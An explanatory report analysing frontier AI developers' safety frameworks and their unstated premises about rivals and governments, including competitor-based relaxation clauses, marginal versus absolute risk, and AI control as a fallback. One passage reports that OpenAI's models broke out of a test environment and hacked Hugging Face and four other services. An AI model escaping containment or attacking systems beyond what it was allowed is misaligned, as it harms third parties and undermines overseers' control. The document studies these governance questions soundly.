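# Assumptions about competitors and governments in frontier AI developers' safety plans

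## What the safety plans are and why they involve other companies

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, publish plans for keeping those models from causing severe harm. These harms include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, traces the practice to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That month Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

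A safety plan of this kind covers only the models of the developer that wrote it, but the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If four developers train their models to refuse help with growing a pathogen and a fifth does not, a person who wants that help can use the fifth developer's model. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic also writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one".

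Developers depend on their rivals more for preventing some harms than others. If one company's model refuses to provide a weapon recipe, the person asking can switch to an unguarded model, so the refusal may achieve little. By contrast, a developer that prevents its own AI system from escaping its control removes one source of danger whatever its rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats catastrophe as the second kind of harm. In its economic model of competing AI companies, a catastrophe can begin at any company, each company adds its own part of the hazard, and all of them suffer the result.

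### The kinds of document

Developers write about safety in several kinds of document, and these differ in what they commit the company to.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as plans to evaluate, monitor and control the most advanced models before and during deployment. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and METR counts four more that have joined since.

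A developer can also rewrite its own framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Three-quarters of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only human coder. A second set of models, tested on a sample, found a slightly lower share but the same overall direction.

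A **compliance document** explains how a developer meets a particular law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic wrote its counterpart, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the Californian law. That law requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so it can matter which document contains a given promise. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from its safety framework to its compliance document, and that the company's public account of the revision did not connect the two.

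A **technical safety agenda** describes the research that a developer expects will make very capable AI safe. A framework may require safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, and the agenda explains how the company hopes to build them. The outside panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, treats two lines of work as dominant: interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings, and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Panel members questioned both, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

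A technical safety agenda involves competitors because safety research uses the same chips that serve customers and train stronger models. In the baseline scenario, Gan assumes that a company racing at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. To increase the safety share, a developer must take computing power from paying customers or from the work that keeps it level with its rivals.

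The **chief executive's essay** gives that person's view of what is coming and what companies and governments should do. It doesn't commit the company to anything, but it can include reasoning that a formal policy leaves out. For example, Gan cites a 2026 piece by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the argument that a company that slows its capability research may lose commercial leadership to a rival.

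### How many companies have a safety framework

Twelve developers have published a safety framework, by Zhu's September 2026 count: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but it has not grown since December 2025, when METR listed the same twelve.

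Four strong competitors had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded nine leading companies in July 2026: the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had promised one. An older copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes both (Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu AI) among the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but published nothing. Z.ai has since helped to write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how developers should handle the risks of models that anyone can download. This guide is for developers in general, so it does not add a thirteenth company to Zhu's count.

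The twelve frameworks also differ considerably, and some companies evidently promise much less than others. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Several companies have revised their frameworks since, so these counts may have changed. Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks.

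### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a promise that the developer will have certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The ability is called a capability threshold, and the protections are called safeguards. Safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, and defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

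For example, OpenAI's rule on biological weapons starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause severe harm. From this, OpenAI derives a threshold, "High", which a model reaches if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company then tests the model, trying to draw out everything it can do so that the results don't understate the danger. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model, and suitable security during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers abilities such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

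A safety plan depends heavily on who decides whether the risk is small enough. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models, but the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI to end that power.

Under this basic form of the rule, a developer must put the safeguards in place when its model reaches the threshold, whatever its rivals do. A competitor clause adds a second condition that makes the developer's obligations depend partly on their conduct. Anthropic sets out such conditions in a separate appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

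### Absolute risk and marginal risk

If a rule in a safety plan takes competitors into account, the developer has to say whether it is measuring absolute or marginal risk. **Absolute risk** is all the risk a model poses, regardless of what other models exist. **Marginal risk** is the risk the model adds to a stated baseline, which may be a world where a competitor's model is already in use.

A small calculation separates the two. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from one kind of attack by multiplying three quantities:

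expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm due to AI is then the figure with AI minus the figure without it. In an invented case, attackers make 100 attempts a year, of which 1 percent succeed without AI and 3 percent succeed with the help of an unguarded model. Successful attacks rise from one a year to three, so the model accounts for two. If a second company releases an equally capable unguarded model, its absolute risk is also two attacks a year, because it would cause that many if it were the only model. Its marginal risk, measured against a world that already has the first model, is zero, provided that it attracts no new attackers and gives existing ones no more help than the first model does.

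The choice of baseline therefore largely determines whether a competitor's release changes a company's risk assessment. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's equivalent compares it with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a dangerous model. A baseline made of competitors' current models would change with every release, so a model judged dangerous in January could be judged harmless by June. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework also uses marginal risk to make its risk assessment depend on other actors, so one document can contain both a fixed baseline and a moving one.

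### Collective action problems and races to the bottom

Developers and their critics often explain the pull of competition with two terms from the social sciences.

A **collective action problem** arises when everyone would gain from a measure but each party has reason to leave the cost to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives security as an example. A company benefits when its competitors protect their systems better, but would rather avoid the expense of doing the same. The companies may all agree that more security would be good and still spend too little on it.

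In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their standards in response to one another. If one company sets a looser trigger for its safeguards and releases its model a month sooner, the others face pressure to loosen theirs. Anterola and colleagues think the differences between existing frameworks make this easier, because companies often rely on private tests and outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can then speed up a release while claiming that its commitments resemble everyone else's.

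An agreement to share costs can help with a collective action problem, while a race to the bottom calls for a minimum standard that every competitor must meet and a way to check that they do. Anterola and colleagues propose such a standard, with a shared way of measuring it, but they add that enforcement would need a body with powers to audit and impose consequences.

### The three premises

When a developer's plan has to deal with models the developer does not control, it tends to lean on one or more of these premises:

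1. Rivals will adopt comparable safeguards.
2. Governments will act in time.
3. Restraint by one company alone is futile.

The first is a prediction about other companies. Google DeepMind treats "similar levels of protection" at other companies as a condition of success, because its own measures protect the public much less without them. This condition is demanding, since a rival may have a framework with weaker thresholds or fail to follow a strong one.

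The second premise concerns whether public authorities will act in time. A well-designed law can still arrive after the models it was meant to govern. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 18 months are an assumption, but if that figure were roughly right, a rule that took two years to pass and enforce would miss the whole period.

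Unlike the other two, the third premise is a claim about cause and effect: if one company alone slowed down, held back a model or adopted strict safeguards, the danger to the public would stay about the same, and the company would lose its place among the leading developers. People easily confuse the stronger and weaker forms of this claim. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports the weaker claim that acting alone is a poor substitute for acting together, but not the stronger claim that acting alone is "futile", meaning that it achieves nothing.

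A developer usually relies on the third premise when the first two look doubtful. If rivals adopt comparable safeguards, the developer can keep its own without losing much ground to competitors. If they do not, governments may compel them. If governments fail as well, the developer must choose between keeping expensive safeguards alone and relaxing them, and the third premise gives it a reason to relax them. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 followed this reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of them cited competitors' behaviour.

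The first and third premises also conflict. The first holds only if companies will adopt burdensome safeguards, but the third gives every company a reason to wait until the others have done so. If all the leading developers act on the third premise, they make the first one false. Their public statements about slowing down are already conditional in this way. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. None of the companies committed to going first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that each call depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

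## How to find the premises a plan does not state

Developers seldom list claims about rivals and governments among their assumptions. A reader can test whether a plan depends on such a claim by supposing the claim is false and checking which parts of the plan would still work.

### The test

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the outcome the developer promises.
2. Suppose that the developer does everything it plans to do, and that all of it works.
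3. Add a capable rival with no safeguards, and ask whether the outcome still follows.
4. Take that rival away, suppose instead that no government passes or enforces a relevant law, and ask again.

If the outcome no longer follows, the plan depends on the premise the reader has just removed. Step 2 keeps technical doubts out of the answer. For example, a misuse filter might fail, but that would be a fault in the filter, unrelated to other companies.

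Whether a plan relies on an unstated premise about competitors depends on how broadly the developer words its promise. The promise "Our model will not help anyone make a biological weapon" can stay true however careless a rival is, but the broader promise "Nobody will make a biological weapon with help from AI" may become false as soon as one rival releases a model without safeguards.

Developers use the claim that one company's restraint is futile to justify a decision, so finding it in a plan takes a different question. If a company could reduce the danger by slowing down alone, would it still have a good reason to continue at full speed? According to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally. If they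 could, their own view of safety would be a reason to do it. But "could not" may mean either that slowing down alone would do no good or only that it would harm the company too much.

Premises also differ in how firmly a reader can attribute them to the developer. The developer states some openly, as conditions of success. Others are implied, because the plan cannot achieve its promised outcome without them. A critic may also attribute a premise to the developer when the plan could succeed without it, or when the text leaves unclear whether the developer holds it. The critic may still be right, but needs evidence from outside the text.

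### Google DeepMind's technical agenda

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) while avoiding incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This AGI would match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The agenda is still current. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Shah and Farquhar (2026), calls it the best place to read their team's overall vision.

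Shah and colleagues list five core assumptions:

| Assumption | What they expect | What follows for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Developers keep improving AI by scaling up computation and data, using learning and search | Safety methods should fit the way companies already train models |
| No human ceiling | AI will not stop improving at the level of the best humans | People will need help from AI to supervise AI |
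| Uncertain timelines | The date is unclear, but powerful systems by 2030 are plausible | The company must be able to apply safeguards at short notice |
| Possible acceleration | AI that automates research could speed up its own development | AI may have to do more of the safety research |
| Approximate continuity | Abilities will not jump far without large increases in computing power and research effort | Researchers can test their methods as they go and leave more distant dangers for later |

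All five assumptions concern the technology. Shah and colleagues defend them over more than twenty pages, and in effect apply the test to the first by considering what would happen if it were wrong. If progress under current methods stalled, much of their research would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a different kind of AI became dominant, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate.

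The same method works for competition, starting with **misuse**, where a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Google DeepMind plans to train its models to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use, restrict access and protect the weights from theft. If all of this works but a rival does none of it, attackers can switch to the rival's model and the harm can still happen. Shah and colleagues state this premise in a passage on limitations, writing that "it is key that all frontier developers implement the necessary mitigations", but they do not include it in their list of five assumptions.

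They mention another condition outside the list, which is that dangerous abilities will first appear in frontier models from centralised development. If attackers could instead get the same abilities by combining several easily reproduced components, they could rebuild any protected component without its safeguards. This condition affects how many organisations have to cooperate. A few large developers might agree on common safeguards, but thousands of small ones almost certainly would not.

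The answer is less clear for **misalignment**, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind wants to train models to pursue the right goals, and to limit the damage through monitoring and access controls if that fails. These measures work whatever rivals do, but they cover only Google DeepMind's own systems. Shah and colleagues say they aim both to build AGI that avoids severe harm and to address risks to humanity. Google DeepMind could build such an AGI even if a rival were careless, but addressing risks to humanity implies that rivals must also keep their systems under control.

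Competition can affect even the narrower promise, because safety work takes time and computing power. Shah and colleagues leave some dangers for later, including those from superintelligence, and expect to foresee them as long as safety research speeds up along with capability research. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety work, named a similar condition when speaking for himself on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that AI that accelerates capability research should accelerate safety research too, "as long as you're willing to spend compute on it". A company with a faster rival may be less willing. The plan thus implies that competition will leave Google DeepMind enough time and computing power for safety work, or that Google DeepMind will accept falling behind.

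The agenda also includes design choices that make a model safer but worse in some other way. For example, a developer can limit how much a model explores during training, which prevents some forms of cheating but can rule out creative solutions. A rival that rejects such trade-offs may end up with the more attractive product. Shah seems aware of this problem. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a longer transcript of the interview, the host asks about an internal limit on how much a model can reason without writing down its steps. Shah thinks a company could adopt one, but he prefers an industry standard because it would be "much more stable".

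Without a new law, Google DeepMind could still train, monitor and secure its own models, so it could carry out most of its technical programme. But it could not make rivals do the same, and a law might be the only way to compel those that refuse. The programme also does not cover structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. One example is a gradual loss of human control as AI takes over more political and economic decisions. Shah and colleagues consider these risks out of scope because addressing them often requires "new norms or institutions".

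Shah and colleagues also leave the race between companies out of scope, but they write that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". This is a cautious version of the futility claim. The research programme does not depend on it, because Google DeepMind would have good reason to study oversight and monitoring even if restraint by one company worked well. The claim matters more for the decision to keep building stronger models, which the paper mostly takes as given.

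The technical assumptions make timely government action harder to count on. Approximate continuity means only that abilities grow smoothly with computing power and research effort. Shah and colleagues explicitly do not assume any limit on progress per month or year. If AI starts to automate research, safety researchers can use it to keep up, but legislatures may not. Shah said that governance takes different skills, so AI that speeds up capability research may not help governments as much, and that officials may not want to use it. He said he didn't "really know what to do about" this problem.

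Google DeepMind has since prepared a fallback in case one of its technical methods fails. The team currently relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out. If that stops working, Shah and Farquhar expect to turn to AI control, which means limiting what a possibly untrustworthy model can do. Their summary includes no equivalent fallback in case rivals never adopt safeguards.

### OpenAI's statements

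OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement of principles, says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The statement's main technical assumption is that AI improves through a series of increasingly useful systems rather than in one sudden leap. OpenAI concludes that it should release models step by step, so that it can learn from real use and society has time to adapt.

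If a rival released a much stronger model without safeguards, OpenAI would still learn from its own releases, but the time society has to adapt would also depend on the rival's schedule. Only part of the case for gradual release would hold, so the full case relies on an unstated premise that other developers will not move much faster or more carelessly.

OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that it depends on others, writing that making AGI safe and beneficial for everyone "cannot be achieved by any single organization". It lists its own contributions, such as publishing safety research, sharing tests, funding outside work and supporting government institutes. These may well encourage others to act, but OpenAI does not explain what it would do if others failed to act.

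OpenAI's 2026 statements go further. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief executive and chief scientist, make an automated AI researcher one of its three main goals. They expect that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They believe people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to act as people intend. They also call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

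An automated researcher can speed up capabilities as well as alignment, so somebody may need to slow development. If the international organisation never forms, that task falls to OpenAI itself. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This fallback is important because it requires nothing from rivals or governments, but it conflicts with the claim that holding back alone achieves nothing.

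Yet Pachocki gives two reasons why OpenAI would find it hard to hold back for long. He describes AI-driven research as "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He also thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against dangerous AI built by others. OpenAI could therefore lose its place at the frontier and some of the defences it hopes to build if it paused for long. Pachocki considers broader measures necessary, including mandatory safety standards and international coordination.

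OpenAI has held back once, in a limited way. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause in August. But OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own controls, and it has not yet faced the harder case, in which its models seem to work well and a rival is about to overtake it.

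Three days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical work inside individual companies "will not be enough" and asked Congress for mandatory safety rules (Lehane, 2026). Until Congress acts, Lehane writes, OpenAI will support state laws and work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". This makes the plan less dependent on Congress but more dependent on competitors, because voluntary standards only work if rivals agree to them.

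### Anthropic's review of its 2023 expectations

Developers rarely go back and check what they once expected of others. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version had sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined the levels up to ASL-3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly for later. Anthropic describes what it had hoped the policy would achieve and how each hope turned out:

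| Expectation in 2023 | Anthropic's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition for launching models | Met: it built better filters against weapons-related misuse and activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 |
| Other companies would introduce similar policies | Met in broad terms: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
| Voluntary policies would inform laws | Met: California, New York and the European Union moved to require published frameworks |
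| Models reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger | Mostly not met: test results were too ambiguous |
| Governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company | Not met: government action was slow, and politics turned towards competitiveness and growth |

The 2023 policy depended on that last expectation. Anthropic had recognised from the start that some later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by state-level actors, would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. Without government help, it might be unable to keep its promise for the higher levels. Anthropic now cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

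The successes are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Anthropic counts the expectation about rivals as met because other companies published broadly similar frameworks, but it credits only "some companies" with misuse filters like its own. Laws that require companies to publish frameworks do not give a single company the help it would need to withstand a hostile state.

Anthropic's expectation that governments would act depended partly on the technical premise that tests would give clear answers in time. The company had planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold to persuade others to act, but it found that it often could not tell whether its models had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported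 a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Shah relies on a similar premise. Asked why he does not work on slowing AI down, he told 80,000 Hours that the main obstacle to a global pause is disagreement about whether AI will take over the world. He thinks good scientific evidence would do the most to resolve that disagreement. He considers a takeover unlikely and thinks the evidence may never justify a pause. Evidence of an AI system plotting against its developer might be more persuasive than a biology test, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt that such evidence will arrive early or be clear.

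Anthropic's account also calls for some caution, because the company was judging its old policy while explaining why it had replaced it. In the interview, which the host, Wiblin, dates to 4 December 2025, Shah offered a different explanation for weakened promises. He said that a company that wants to escape a commitment can simply rewrite it, and that Anthropic had already softened some of its wording in earlier revisions. Shah works for a competitor, but he thought the softening was sensible. Both explanations may be true. Slow governments gave Anthropic a reason to change its policy, and the change was easy because the policy was voluntary. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

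### Premises that critics read in

Some premises come from critics rather than from the developers' texts. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with several key assumptions that he thinks underlie OpenAI's principles, but calls OpenAI's document strong if one accepts them. A reader who uses a critic's list of assumptions should check each one against the original text, because OpenAI might reject the critic's wording of its views.

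Vague writing makes this harder, because a critic may mistake a gap in the explanation for an assumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published one author's response to the same principles. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects both to OpenAI's strategy and to how the company communicates it, and says the two objections are difficult to separate.

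A commenter on *Google DeepMind*, the Alignment Forum post announcing the company's safety agenda, argued that safety there depends less on good plans than on whether the leadership will do "moderately costly things". The four-step test cannot detect this premise, because anyone applying step 2 already assumes that the developer will carry out its plan. Shah partly confirms the criticism in the interview, saying that his team only advises and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule its recommendations. This does not show that the leadership would refuse to do such things, which only its decisions under pressure could settle.

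### Whether a technical paper needs a political plan

Developers have a reasonable reply to much of this. Shah and colleagues write that their paper focuses on Google DeepMind's own approach, so governance issues that require wider engagement are out of scope. They also call technical work "only half of the picture" and consider governance at least as important. Google DeepMind presented the paper as a starting point for conversations with the wider industry. Engineers who know how to monitor an AI system may have no special knowledge of how to pass a law or negotiate with China.

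The reply works best if the company sets out the political half of its plan elsewhere, as OpenAI did in June 2026. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) appeared five days before Altman and Pachocki's plan and proposes a national framework, a stronger federal institution for AI safety and a wider programme to prepare society for AI risks. Read together, the two documents show what the company wants from government while it builds its automated researcher.

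Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published a personal proposal in July 2026, fifteen months after the technical paper. He wants the United States to create a body that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would share new models with this body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If the body could cover every frontier developer, it would help provide the universal safeguards against misuse that Shah and colleagues' plan needs.

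A separate political document does not fully answer the objection, however, because some technical choices depend on political conditions. Google DeepMind can leave certain dangers for later only if it will have the time and computing power to deal with them when they appear. Engineers who design a bridge need not write the traffic laws, but they should state the heaviest load they expect it to carry. Shah and colleagues do this for misuse, stating that every frontier developer must take part, but they do not state how much competitive pressure their own safety work can withstand.

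The same test applies to the political proposals. If the United States never creates the body that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, describes, nobody will screen rivals' models on its behalf or coordinate the slowdown. His proposal explains what he would like governments to do, but the company's technical plan still depends on someone doing it.

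## Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards

If rivals skip their safeguards and governments do not step in, a careful developer has to decide whether to keep its own. Some developers have partly decided in advance by putting a **relaxation clause** in their safety frameworks, which lets them lower their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen frameworks, the twelve in Zhu's count and the Shanghai AI Lab's. It found that at least six companies compare their models with competitors' when they judge risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some do this through an explicit clause, others through how they define a dangerous model.

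### The five elements

Some relaxation clauses are much easier to use than others. The differences show up when each clause is split into five elements:

1. **Trigger:** what a rival must do before the developer may relax.
2. **Proof:** how sure the developer must be that the rival has done it.
3. **Limit on added risk:** how much more dangerous the developer may make the world by relaxing.
4. **Floor:** the protection the developer must keep in any case.
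5. **Disclosure:** what the developer must tell the public or a government.

If a clause had only a trigger, a company could drop every safeguard because of a rumour about a competitor. A standard of proof would prevent that, but the company could still drop every safeguard after confirming the rumour unless the clause also had a limit or a floor. Disclosure lets outsiders check whether the company has followed the other four parts of the clause.

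### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause of this kind, in a short section headed "Marginal risk". The first version, from 2023, had no similar clause.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The capability must fall in one of the three areas that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only in that same area, so a rival's weak biological safeguards would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system. The framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one, which could include a model that no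 customer has ever used.

It is unclear how far the clause applies at the Critical level. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of its own Critical models until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards", but OpenAI does not explain whether a halt counts as a safeguard. If it does, a rival's Critical model could release OpenAI from the most demanding commitment in the document. OpenAI expects to revise the framework before any of its models reaches the Critical level.

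OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred, so a forecast that a rival will soon behave badly is not enough. But OpenAI does not say what tests it would run or promise to have anyone outside the company check the results. Confirming what safeguards a rival has is also hard.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not quantify "meaningfully". The clause also assumes that a second weakly guarded model can add little to the total risk, which critics dispute.

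OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay "more protective" than the other developer's, which it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. But if the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with only slightly stronger ones. Only the limit on added risk would then prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards that far.

OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and share information to show that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The duty to share information covers only that comparison, not OpenAI's evidence about the rival's model or its estimate of the added risk, and OpenAI sets no deadline.

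Under the general rules of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a course of action, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but no outside body has to approve them.

OpenAI also lets rivals affect its decisions in a less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the clause's conditions of rigorous confirmation, a floor and an announcement to this review. Nor does it say whether a higher baseline should count for or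 against finding safeguards sufficient. If it counts in favor, OpenAI could reach much the same result as under the clause without formally lowering a requirement.

The clause is part of version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI still treated as its foundation when it published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. To decide whether to accept a risk under the newer document, OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm against the strength of its safeguards, and the passage describing this does not mention rivals. A decision to relax safeguards under the older document would therefore not by itself release OpenAI from the newer one.

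### Anthropic's wording from 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic began with a much narrower exception. Under its first policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened, when AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities.

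In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader permission, which it kept until February 2026. The last version, a footnote in the May 2025 policy, applies if another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that the developer's actions "pose a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasons that it would then add little to the risk itself, and says it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

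The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in order to stop a catastrophe, while from October 2024 it was enough that loosening them would do little extra harm. The later argument is close to the premise that restraint by one company is futile, applied to a single set of safeguards. The rival could also now be an ordinary competitor rather than a bad actor, and a forecast about that competitor could be enough to justify the change.

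The later clause also changed the government's role. Anthropic would have consulted officials about the decision under the 2023 wording, but the later clause let it decide first and then required it to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause thus relied on a second assumption, that governments would act in time. If the US government did not act, the safeguards could stay low for as long as the rival's did.

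Anthropic's clause set weaker substantive requirements than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to assess whether relaxing its safeguards would add meaningful risk, but Anthropic simply stated that the risk it added would be small. Anthropic also set no minimum level for its safeguards, so the wording would have allowed it to lower them to a rival's level or even further.

Anthropic's procedure was stricter. The footnote is attached to the rule on changing the policy, which suggests that Anthropic would have had to amend the policy to relax its safeguards. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would propose the amendment, and the board would have to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic would also have to publish the new text before it took effect and record what had changed.

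Anthropic now handles comparisons with rivals in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, a report must include extra information if Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers. Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

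### Google DeepMind's wording from 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had no clause letting the company lower its safeguards. In February 2025 the company added a sentence, applying to the whole document, which said that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition concerns rivals' policies and practices, so it could be met even if no rival had built a dangerous model. The sentence set no standard of proof, no limit, no minimum safeguards and no duty to disclose.

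Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025, but in the same revision it added comparisons with other companies' models to the rules for deciding whether a model is acceptable. When the company judges its protections against misuse, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google DeepMind's safeguards therefore still depend on rivals, but the dependence is now in the detailed rules, where a reader who checked only for the deleted sentence would not see it.

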